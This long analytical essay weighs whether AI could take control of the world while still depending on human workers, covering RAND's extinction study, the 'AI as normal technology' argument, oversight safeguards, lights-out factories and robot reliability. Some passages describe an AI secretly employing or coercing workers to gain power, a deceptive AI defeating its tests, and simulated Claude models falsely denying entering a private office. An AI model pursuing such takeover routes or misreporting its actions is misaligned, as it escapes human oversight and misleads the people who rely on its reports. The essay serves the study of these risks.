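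The study is most useful for showing how much an AI would have to do in the physical world, where people could notice. It is weaker evidence of the limits on what AI could do, because it considered known dangers and an AI might invent others. Its threshold was also extinction, so a war that killed 99% of humanity would count as a failure for the AI. The Sociable, a news site, summarised the report as finding that AI could still cause considerable devastation if it had a harmful aim, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

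Vermeer does not think the danger justifies shutting AI down, because people value its benefits highly and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. But he considers it plausible that someone could build an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the gases and watching more closely for pandemics. All three would be worthwhile even if AI never attacked people.

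### An AI could rule people it still needed

An AI that needed workers could employ them. The people who run chip plants and power stations already work for wages. An AI that controlled their employer, or had enough money, could keep paying them, and most would never need to know that their orders came from an AI.

AI Impacts argues that an AI that needed people would have to enslave or persuade everyone with the relevant skills, all over the world, which is much harder than persuading a small group of its own choosing. This seems right for an AI that openly declared itself in charge, but it is much less convincing for one that left everybody in their usual jobs.

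Cotra adds that people could help an AI become self-sufficient. It might manipulate or coerce some of them into building what it needed, perhaps in secret, as a misaligned AI does in the scenario *AI 2027*. The need for human workers would then only delay human extinction, because the workers would be building the machines that would replace them.

An AI might also take power without ever replacing human workers. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly hold firm control of the world while still depending on people for important physical work. Human rulers have always depended on others in this way. Medieval kings, for example, ruled over the peasants who grew their food.

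Dependence on human workers would still give people some bargaining power, as Iran's oil workers showed when they went on strike in 1978. An AI that needed millions of willing workers would have to keep them fed and reasonably cooperative, and it could not ignore a general strike. But the workers would have influence over the AI rather than control of it, because strikers would have to organise even though the AI might be reading their messages, and they could lose their own electricity if they cut off the AI's.

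People could also lose control without anyone dying. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a failure of human oversight, which does not require any deaths. In a scenario from RAND, an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. It could have this control while the engineers at the waterworks were all alive and at their desks.

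The dependence argument is a good reason to doubt that AI would deliberately kill everyone while people still ran most of the production stack, but a much weaker reason to think people would stay in control. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place.

### AI as a normal technology

The second argument is directly about loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, make it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society without escaping human control. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

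Their essay is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. If companies start handing dangerous decisions to unreliable AI, the prediction will look less likely to come true, but the recommendation will become more urgent.

#### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 ways in which organisations use software to predict people's behaviour, such as who will commit a crime. Most of the organisations still used decades-old statistical methods. Complicated models are harder to test, and their mistakes can be hard to find. For example, the health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing but did not help detect the illness early.

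Real-world practice is also slow when errors are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, as better cars could drive in more places and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because developers could not let the cars learn by crashing millions of times.

Organisations also take time to change. Electric motors brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old by the standards of AI, but they show that many people can try a tool without relying on it.

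Slow adoption would give people time to notice problems, but it would not guarantee that they could fix them. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. The handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe is also gradual, yet it ends with people losing control.

#### Capability is not power

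Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need a reason to think that people could stop very capable AI from taking control. They distinguish an AI's capability (what it can do) from its power (its ability to change the world around it). On their account, more capability leads to a loss of control only if it first leads to more power. Many people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep power from a sufficiently capable AI, so they focus on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit what it can affect.

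They also doubt that AI would outclass people who had their own AI tools. They think few real jobs reward rapid calculation as much as chess, where it lets computers beat people. Where a job does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

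The prediction about persuasion matters for a takeover because RAND's third requirement is persuading people to help. But the prediction could be right and still offer little protection, since a worker who accepts good wages from an AI's company isn't knowingly acting against his interests.

#### Ordinary engineering safeguards

Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every decision. They think someone in that role would usually either become a rubber stamp or slow the system so much that a less safe competitor would win. They prefer methods that engineers already use for other dangerous systems:

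- Auditors test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards, and monitors alert a person when it behaves unusually.
- Fail-safes put a broken system into a safe state. Circuit breakers stop it when it crosses a set limit, like the rules that halted trading more readily after the 2010 Flash Crash in American shares.
- Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what it needs for its task.
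- Designers make actions reversible where they can, and use simpler, more reliable AI to watch over more capable AI.

They expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of control, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to supervising machines.

RAND warned in a paper on robotics that a single software update might put millions of robots under the control of a hostile AI, but said existing security practices could reduce this danger if applied properly. For instance, a manufacturer could require separate approval for each update and give every robot an off switch that no software can override. Neither precaution needs a scientific breakthrough, but someone has to pay for it and keep it working.

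Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They argue that an AI that took its orders absurdly literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. This is a good answer to the risk from a clumsy AI, but not from one that behaves well until it has power, as the systems in Karnofsky's scenario do. For that case they rely on developers examining a model's internal workings, other AI helping to detect deception, and further safeguards outside the model. They call deception an engineering problem, but engineers fail to solve some problems in time, and a deceptive AI would be trying to defeat the tests meant to catch it.

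In September 2025 they went further in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, and wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their more recent writing puts more weight on what remains to be done. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call for serious reform of institutions and describe resilience, society's ability to cope with unexpected harm, as the most neglected defence. The two positions are compatible, because people often neglect things that are technically easy, but even effective safeguards won't help much if people neglect them.

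### Competition and the limits of regulation

The safeguards also take time and money. If requiring a person to approve every decision makes a company too slow to compete, then audits, delays and restricted access could also put it at a disadvantage, though a smaller one. The same competitive pressure drives Critch's production web.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that companies have long competed by cutting corners on safety, and that regulation is a known solution. Steamboat owners, meatpackers and mining companies endangered people and left others to bear the consequences until regulation made the companies bear them. Their modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously careless.

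They acknowledge that social media went differently. Competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more heavily on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is much harder to show that an algorithm caused a particular harm than to trace the cause of a car crash. A gradual loss of control would probably look more like social media, since no single decision to trust the AI would do obvious damage.

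When discussing competition between countries, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. A country that runs its reactors carelessly mostly harms itself, so countries never raced to build unsafe ones. But they explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission when the question includes automated armies. Commanders have already adopted AI quickly in work where mistakes kill people. Within two years, rather than decades, Maven went from poor test results to helping choose targets in Iran.

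### The fast progress of 2026

AI development has also sped up since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI help with coding accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports these figures and Anthropic's statement in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company adopted.

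Narayanan and Kapoor's critics worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI still. In September 2025, the two wrote that the field was nowhere near it. That now looks too confident, although people still direct the work of building AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's main defence is that their argument never depended on slow technical progress. Even a brilliant AI would have to wait for factories to be rebuilt, regulators to be satisfied and customers to change their habits.

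This reply is reasonable for hospitals and power stations but weaker for AI companies, which need nobody's permission to use a new model in their own research and have not taken 40 years to do so. Adoption is therefore fastest in the work that produces the next generation of AI, where a loss of oversight could affect every later system.

In a September 2026 note, Narayanan argued that AI could take over every research task that people can clearly specify, and people would still be needed for the work that connects those tasks. He considers this human bottleneck essential for staying in control. In his view, people don't have to check everything, but they need enough points at which they can see what is happening and step in. He warns that fully closed-loop self-improvement could break this balance, and he thinks regulators should target it rather than how much computing power a company uses.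 He also welcomed a statement by OpenAI that nobody should pursue such self-improvement until they can do so safely.

This makes the argument more conditional. The newsletter had already said in a footnote that its thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrived. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to AI researchers in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" something like that changes the pattern, though he was not very worried about it.

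Some critics doubt that the human bottleneck will last. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, sees no reason AI could not learn any job people do, including managing other AIs, since companies can pay people to record themselves working and train AI on the recordings. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people moved into mental work when machines took over physical work, and asks what they would move into if machines took over mental work too.

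Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people would supervise AI, and that society can choose to keep them in that role even if AI could do it faster. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) also treat total automation as one direction among several, and they want more research on AI that works alongside people.

But keeping people in place would become more expensive as AI improved. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep AI under control mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. This incentive holds as long as people catch mistakes that machines miss. Once a sector passes Cotra's supremacy threshold, its output would rise if the people left, and every human checkpoint would cost companies money. Companies would then have little commercial reason to keep the checkpoints, and human control would depend mainly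 on laws that governments were willing to enforce against their own most productive industries.

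## How close factories are to running without people

Cotra's thresholds depend on what a sector would still produce if its people left. A single factory can also be judged by how long it would keep producing. The Belgian car plant with the 60-second cycle would probably stop after about a minute. The best lights-out factories could keep going for weeks, until a part broke or the materials ran out.

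### What people still do in a dark factory

Fanuc has run its robot plant in Japan as a lights-out factory since 2001. In 2003 a Fanuc vice-president, Gary Zywiol, said the company turned off the heating and air conditioning there as well as the lights. The robots were making about 50 new robots a day at the time. The claim that they can work unsupervised for up to 30 days also dates from 2003 and comes from Fanuc.

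The plant has reached the level of autonomy where machines do the production work and people maintain them. It reached that level with ordinary programming, long before large language models, but most factories still have not done so 25 years later.

The main reason, according to Singh (2026) in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, is that unattended production works best when a factory makes large numbers of the same thing. A machining cell that produces one part for weeks can run through the night by itself. A pallet changer brings in fresh metal, a robot loads it, gauges measure each part during cutting, and software monitors tool wear. People typically remove the finished parts, clamp new blanks into their holders and set up the cell for its next product. If a holder drifts slightly out of position overnight, the cell handles the problem badly because it cannot exercise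 judgement.

Cost also keeps people in some factories where the technology to run without them exists. A cell that runs alone needs spare sensors, automatic inspection and a lot of work to connect machines from different makers and decades. Singh writes that firms with steady demand recover this expense and that workshops with short production runs rarely do.

It is hard to find out how many people still work in highly automated factories. Philips makes electric razors in the Netherlands with 128 robots, and a common account of the plant mentions only nine workers, who check quality at the end of the line. When the New York Times visited in 2012, it reported several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as at a Philips plant in China that did the same work by hand. The larger number presumably includes people who tend the machines. Although the Dutch plant needs far fewer workers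 than the Chinese one, it would still stop without them.

Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing is the best-known recent case. According to ChinaTechNews' *‘So much to learn from China!’* (2026), Xiaomi says the factory runs day and night without production workers on the floor. It can supposedly make a phone every second and up to 10 million phones a year. Both figures describe maximum capacity rather than actual output, and they are inconsistent, since a phone every second around the clock would come to more than 31 million a year. Xiaomi's claim covers only production workers, so the factory could still have many technicians, inspectors and people delivering components.

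Reporters for Xinhua, China's state news agency, described two less famous plants in September. At Shenyang Machine Tool, Wu and Hong (2026), in *探访“黑灯工厂”*, found a workshop almost empty of people at ten o'clock at night. Driverless carts brought workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, where robot arms picked them up and clamped them in place. The company has converted three workshops this way. People still enter the building, and the company's AI raises an alarm if it detects an open flame or somebody smoking.

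Wang Xianchun, a section head at Shenyang, said that each worker used to look after one or two machines and load them by hand, and that the automated line had raised productivity by 50%. If he meant output per worker, the same output now needs two-thirds as many people, which is a useful reduction but much smaller than the phrase "dark factory" suggests.

The other plant belongs to Guanbaoshan Mining, part of the steel company Ansteel. Two large mills grind ore while robots inspect the equipment and sweep the floor. Wu and Hong write that machines carry out every step from raw material to finished product, but staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. Guanbaoshan is therefore at best on the same rung as Fanuc, and arguably a little lower, since Fanuc's robots can go for weeks without supervision.

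*Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that robots at the Munich factory of Agile Robots, a German company, assemble other robots, including a humanoid, but people still do the trickiest work, such as the hands and final assembly. The factory has not yet reached the level of automation that Fanuc reached in 2001, though its product is more complicated. Because its robots cannot make their own hands, it is also some way from the self-copying factories in Forethought's second stage.

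### Why repair comes next

Factories can run unattended for longer only if breakdowns can be predicted. Engineers hope to do this with digital twins, which are software models that use live data from machines to forecast wear. A good digital twin could detect that a cutting tool was getting blunt and order a replacement before the tool spoiled any parts.

Most factories are not close to running without people. Singh cites interviews with maintenance staff who mostly described pilot projects or narrow uses, such as spotting unusual readings. Many supposed digital twins are dashboards that receive data from a machine but can't send it instructions, so someone has to monitor them. The software also has to be able to order a tool change unsupervised, and managers have to trust it enough to allow that.

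Even if a factory could predict every fault, the repairs would still have to be done. Changing a tool is easy to automate because every replacement has the same shape and goes in the same place. Finding a cracked cable behind a motor, taking off the covers and fitting a new cable is much harder to automate. Guanbaoshan's robots can inspect and clean, which is easier than repair. A machine that reliably found faults would save technicians a lot of time, but factories would still need them.

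### Chips, ore and electricity

Some of the most automated workplaces in the world are in the supply chain for AI. In modern chip plants, automatic carriers move sealed boxes of silicon wafers between machines, and software decides where each box goes. People mostly watch the process and repair the equipment. ASE, a Taiwanese company that packages and tests chips, says it has 56 lights-out factories.

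Yet TSMC had more than 80,000 employees at the end of 2024. That figure is an imprecise measure of how many people keep its machines running, because it includes many research and office staff and excludes engineers from the companies that build the machines, who often work inside their customers' plants. Chip-making is at the same level of automation as Fanuc, and it may depend more on skilled maintenance than almost any other industry at that level.

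Mining companies have moved many operators away from the mine. For years, Rio Tinto has supervised driverless trucks in north-western Australia from a centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. But crews at the mine still change tyres, repair engines and lay explosives. Guanbaoshan covers the next step, in which mills turn ore into something a steelworks can use.

Staffing varies more at power stations. Many hydroelectric stations and solar farms are normally unstaffed, with crews visiting for inspections and repairs. A large nuclear power station employs several hundred people, partly because regulators require trained operators. Wu and Hong mention that four-legged robots from the Chinese company Deep Robotics are already used in the power industry, firefighting and security patrols. If everyone left, a solar farm might run far longer than Fanuc's 30 days, since panels have few moving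 parts. The grid connecting it to a data centre would probably fail before the farm did.

### General Motors and Tesla tried to go faster

Companies have overestimated automation before. Roger Smith, who became chairman of General Motors in 1981, spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and machinery. The showpiece was the Hamtramck assembly plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985 with about 260 robots. Journalists reported that some of the robots painted each other instead of the cars and that others welded doors shut.

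Singh blames high costs and poor sensors for the failure of early lights-out projects. This fits Hamtramck well, because a robot without good sensors will follow its program even when the car is in the wrong place. Organisation was also a problem. GM ran a joint venture with Toyota at a plant in Fremont, California, where much of the workforce came from a GM plant that had closed. The Fremont plant did better than GM's newest plants with fairly ordinary machinery, because Toyota's methods encouraged workers to find faults and stop the line.

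Tesla later bought the Fremont factory and made a similar mistake there. Elon Musk wanted robots to do almost all the work on the Model 3, but production fell far behind schedule. In April 2018 he wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that humans were underrated. Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyor belts and set up another assembly line in a large tent, with more people and simpler equipment. That summer, Tesla reached its target of 5,000 cars a week.

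Tesla used a robot to place a fluffy fibreglass mat on top of each battery pack. The robot often failed to pick up the mat, and engineers spent a long time trying to fix the problem. Then they checked what the mat was for, found that cars without it were no noisier, and removed it. This example supports both sides of the dispute over dexterity. An expensive robot could not reliably pick up a soft material, but a small change to the product made the task unnecessary.

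Forecasters outside the car industry did no better. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) collects old predictions of when general-purpose or household robots would arrive. In 1983 a Wall Street analyst said the real market for personal robots was ten years away. In 2005 a South Korean minister predicted a robot in every Korean household by 2020. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they are weaker evidence about machines that can now see a misplaced part. Tesla is the more worrying precedent because its robots had cameras and modern software, and people still had to rescue the production line.

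### Five million robots, mostly following a script

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, estimates that factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year (IFR, 2026), but the total rose by only about 400,000, so roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. At 9% a year, the total would double in eight years. Binder's fully automated economy would double its output in about one year, so these figures show no sign of an industrial explosion yet.

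China has by far the most robots. In May, IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) put China's total at around 2 million, about 4.5 times Japan's, and its share of new installations at 54%. Those figures come from the previous year's survey. The Chinese government also grades "smart" factories, which may still employ many workers. Wu and Hong report more than 56,000 at the basic level, over 9,000 at the advanced level, and 15 at the top level.

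Outside factories, companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, an increase of 24%. Transport and logistics accounted for 117,000 of them.

The number of robots is a poor measure of how autonomous factories are. Rivière and Denain (2026) note in *Where Autonomy Works*, a study for Epoch AI, that the large majority of industrial robots follow a script or have a human operator. A typical arm welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. A million more such arms would make cars cheaper but would not help a factory deal with a fault that nobody had planned for.

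Rivière and Denain looked for robots that could sense their surroundings and decide what to do, and rated them task by task in February 2026. They found that companies were already using such robots to pick items in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles items from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls for help in the rare cases when it can't. Roboticists told them that such systems were over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot seems to unload heavy boxes faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

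Assembly was much further behind. No one had tried to get a robot to connect all the cables inside a computer case, and in the closest attempt at assembling flat-pack furniture, a person had to drive the screws. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, claimed that its humanoid robots plugged flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. This is good evidence, but only about one job in one plant. Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is getting robots to apply their skills to new objects and places, which most demonstrations didn't test.

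### What general-purpose robots can do now

Robots have improved a lot since February. In November Google DeepMind announced a new model for controlling them, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable yet. In the most relevant test, on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 moved loose metal brackets into containers for the assembly line. One AI model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (Gasgoo, 2026) reports that the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

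The 96% figure comes from Google, and the project is still a proof of concept. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), points out that the company did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long the task took or how fast the line moved. A robot that succeeded in 96 of 100 slow attempts would be much less useful than one that kept up that rate for months at full speed.

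Small error rates matter because factory work has many steps. If each step has a 96% chance of success, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%.

| Success per step | All 10 steps succeed | All 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 66% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

This calculation may underestimate the Mercedes robot. If the 96% refers to filling a whole container, each individual movement must have been more reliable than that. Robots can also try again. If the robot detected every failure and could retry once with the same chance of success, its reliability per step would rise to 99.84%, and it would complete ten steps about 98% of the time. Detecting mistakes can therefore improve reliability more than a slightly better grip, provided the first attempt didn't damage anything.

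The same numbers determine how often a person would have to help. A robot that placed a bracket every ten seconds with 96% success would fail about 14 times an hour. At 99.9%, it would fail about once every three hours, so one technician could handle the failures of a whole row of robots. At either rate, the robots would not come close to Fanuc's month without supervision unless they could recover from their own failures.

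Brackets are also fairly easy to handle, and robots fail more often at harder tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives Google's figures for the previous model, released in July. With one set of many-fingered hands, the Apollo robot could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time. It succeeded 44% of the time at tying a rubbish bag and 32% of the time at using a dustpan. Google says the new model raised success rates by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task. Even if the dustpan rate doubled to 64%, the robot would still fail about one time in three.

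#### Language models as robot drivers

General-purpose language models can now control robots as well. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis had about nine of them control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model was given ten household and light industrial tasks. It got five practice attempts at a task, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details.

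OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. Astra also succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor, which is the most factory-like of the ten tasks. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put only five dishes in the rack.

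The five practice attempts may matter more than the score. Benjie Holson told Scientific American that robot companies usually teach a new task by having someone operate the robot remotely hundreds of times. A model that could learn a factory job from a few attempts and its own notes would remove much of the set-up work that lights-out factories still need people to do. But in simulation robots don't wear out and parts don't arrive bent, so good results there may not carry over to a real plant.

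How well a language model can control a robot depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that could already move the robot. This suggests a division of labour like the one at Mercedes, with one system planning and another handling the movement.

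Results on real robots are weaker, though they are improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into one index. For five of these tests, which the firm has followed since January 2025, it measures the share of tasks on which the best system succeeds at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% over the year to August, then to 43% by late November. Most of the recent jump came from language models, while models built specially for robots kept improving at the slower rate.

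On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model still succeeds only one time in ten. A single attempt takes roughly three minutes and costs about $12 in AI use alone. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. At Binder's wage of $30 an hour, a person would have to spend nearly four hours on one task to cost as much.

Playground calculates that if progress continued at the pace since September, the best system would finish about nine in ten of these tasks within a year, at about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster projection is fragile because it depends on three months of data and two model releases eight days apart. Playground also sells robot evaluations and benefits from interest in them. But even the slower projection is a large improvement for one year, and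 the faster one, if it came true, would make Lee's fifty-year median harder to defend.

#### Robots that misread the room

An unstaffed factory also has to rely on what its robots report. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, both through written descriptions and by having them control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in.

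Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't show how often failures would happen in practice. Dangers to toddlers also wouldn't arise in an empty factory. But a false report could still be expensive there. If a maintenance robot wrongly reported that it had tightened a valve and nobody checked, the problem could spread through the plant before any sensor detected it.

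### When the AI is the manager

Factories also need someone to order materials, set prices and deal with customers. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic describes how it and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers and talked to customers in a chat program. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves when Claude asked them to, so the shop was on the lowest rung of the ladder.

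Claude easily found suppliers for unusual requests, but it ran the shop badly and lost money. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better record-keeping tools had mostly stopped losing money. When the Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom that month, journalists talked it into giving its stock away, and the machine ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

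These tests are old by the standards of AI, and current models would very likely do better. They are most useful for showing where the AI was weak. The arithmetic was easy, but the AI tended to accommodate customers who kept trying to take advantage of it. An AI managing a factory would face the same pressure from suppliers who overcharge and customers who dispute the bill, with far more money at stake. Running a shop also gives an AI no practice at production decisions, such as whether to stop a furnace.

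### How to tell that machines have moved up

The next step for Fanuc, Xiaomi and the Chinese plants is to automate maintenance and repair. An inspector could test this by disabling a randomly chosen motor, leaving the building, and seeing whether the plant found the fault, fitted a new motor and returned to normal output. This would be more convincing than a longer run without people, because better bearings could extend a run from 30 days to 60 without any machine making repairs. If a plant could find and repair most common faults without people over a year, including some its designers had not prepared for, people would no longer be essential to its everyday upkeep.

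The owners would also have to publish the hours that people worked, on site and remotely, including contractors, remote operators and engineers from the machine makers. Otherwise a company could claim success by moving its staff off site. The hours would still depend on more than what the machines can do, since an insurer or a regulator might require a technician even if the machines could run without one. It would help to record what each person did and whether production would have stopped without that work.

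The humanoid robots at Mercedes would next need to work whole shifts at the speed of the line, handle several kinds of part, and need human help no more often than a warehouse robot does. An AI manager could show comparable progress by running an ordinary business at a profit for a year while suppliers and customers tried to cheat it.

To reach the top rung, a plant would also have to get its replacement parts from other plants that ran without people. At Agile Robots' Munich factory, robots would first have to take over work on the hands and final assembly, which would be an early sign of progress.

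## Whether the last tasks that need people matter

Even the most automated factories still need a few people to mend cables, set up new jobs and fit robot hands. Binder thinks industry could grow enormously while people still did work like this. Lee thinks this work will keep AI dependent on people for decades. Both could be right, because an economy that still needs some human labour can become very large without being self-sufficient.

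### Why one task in 20 allows twentyfold growth

Binder supposes that people must still do one in every 20 tasks. Workers from the automated tasks could move to the remaining ones, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He expects that by then somebody will probably have worked out how to automate those tasks too.

Let *h* be the share of the original human work that people still have to do. If a unit of output used to take 100 hours of labour and *h* is 5%, it now takes five hours. A workforce of the same size can therefore support 20 times as many units. In general:

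largest possible output ÷ original output = 1/*h*

If *h* is 1%, the limit is 100-fold. Growing 20-fold takes just over four doublings, and growing 100-fold takes between six and seven. If output doubled every one to three years, as Binder's growth estimates suggest, engineers would have about 4 to 13 years to automate the last 5% of the work before labour ran short, or 7 to 20 years to automate the last 1%.

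In the formula, *h* must be a share of working hours, not of tasks, since one task in 20 could easily take up half the day. The formula also assumes that the economy keeps making the same mix of things. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the fastest-growing economy devotes about four times as large a share of its output to construction as today's does. If all the remaining human work were on building sites, each unit of output would need about four times as much human work, and the limit would fall from 20-fold to about fivefold.

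The freed workers would also have to learn their new jobs. If a job takes five years to learn and output doubles every year, the economy will need 32 times as many people in that job by the time today's trainees finish. An AI that gave instructions through an earpiece could shorten the training for much of this work, but it would help less with jobs that depend on tacit knowledge.

### Jobs that are far apart

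Binder's calculation treats labour as a single pool. The jobs Lee has in mind, in mines and crawl spaces and up telephone poles, are too scattered for the people who do them to all live in one area.

If machines take over 95% of the work at a remote pumping station with a crew of four, only a fifth of one person's job remains. But if somebody has to be there during working hours, the station still needs one full-time worker, which is 25% of the original labour. Output can then grow at most fourfold without more workers, rather than 20-fold. If somebody has to be there day and night, the station needs more than four people on 40-hour weeks, so automation saves no labour.

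Many scattered jobs are easier than this. Telephone crews already travel from pole to pole, and a station that pumped ten times as much water might still need only one attendant. So scattered work adds a lot to the number of people an industry needs to operate at all, but it may add far fewer for each extra unit of output.

Lee did not know whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. The world has about five billion people of working age, so even 500 million would be a tenth of them. Scattered jobs would probably lower Binder's limit without preventing very fast growth. They are a much bigger problem for Cotra's forecast, which allows for no human workers.

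### What economists make of weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, get a far smaller gain when people keep 5% of tasks. They suppose that machines become infinitely productive at the other 95%. Output still can't become infinite, because every task is essential and the remaining ones hold back the rest. These are what economists call weak links. Output rises by a factor of:

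(1/*h*)^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Here *h* is the remaining tasks' share of costs, and *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If *σ* is zero, every product needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so extra steel is useless without extra welding. Jones and Tonetti mostly use 0.3, which gives a gain of about 3.6-fold when *h* is 5% and 7.2-fold when it is 1%.

This is much lower than Binder's 20-fold because the formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, which assumes that no displaced workers move to them. Binder assumes that all displaced workers move, but his arithmetic allows no substitution between tasks. In a simple economy where people initially did all the work, the effects of moving workers and substituting between tasks multiply, so the gain would be 20 × 3.6, or about 72-fold. This calculation shows that the disagreement is largely about whether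 workers can change jobs, but it isn't a forecast, because real machines aren't infinitely productive.

Whether the last tasks that need people matter also depends on which economy we measure. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten, playing professional sport, and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Binder answers that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters is irrelevant to how fast machines can build more machines. He is right about physical output, but GDP also counts babysitters' work. Another of Jones and Tonetti's examples, rewiring a renovated building, is closer to the work Lee worries about.

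History gives some support to the idea of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. But computers could do only some tasks, and people still had to do the rest.

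In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the last few tasks make little difference for a long time. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or eventually keep none. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and the last tasks start to matter within a few decades. Income would become infinite shortly before 2060 if machines took over every task (the model has no physical limits), but not if people kept a few tasks permanently. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because it predicts earlier automation than Jones does.

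The model also has a fixed list of tasks, but firms can eliminate tasks, as Tesla did when it stopped putting a fibreglass mat on its battery packs. This reduces *h* even if robots don't improve.

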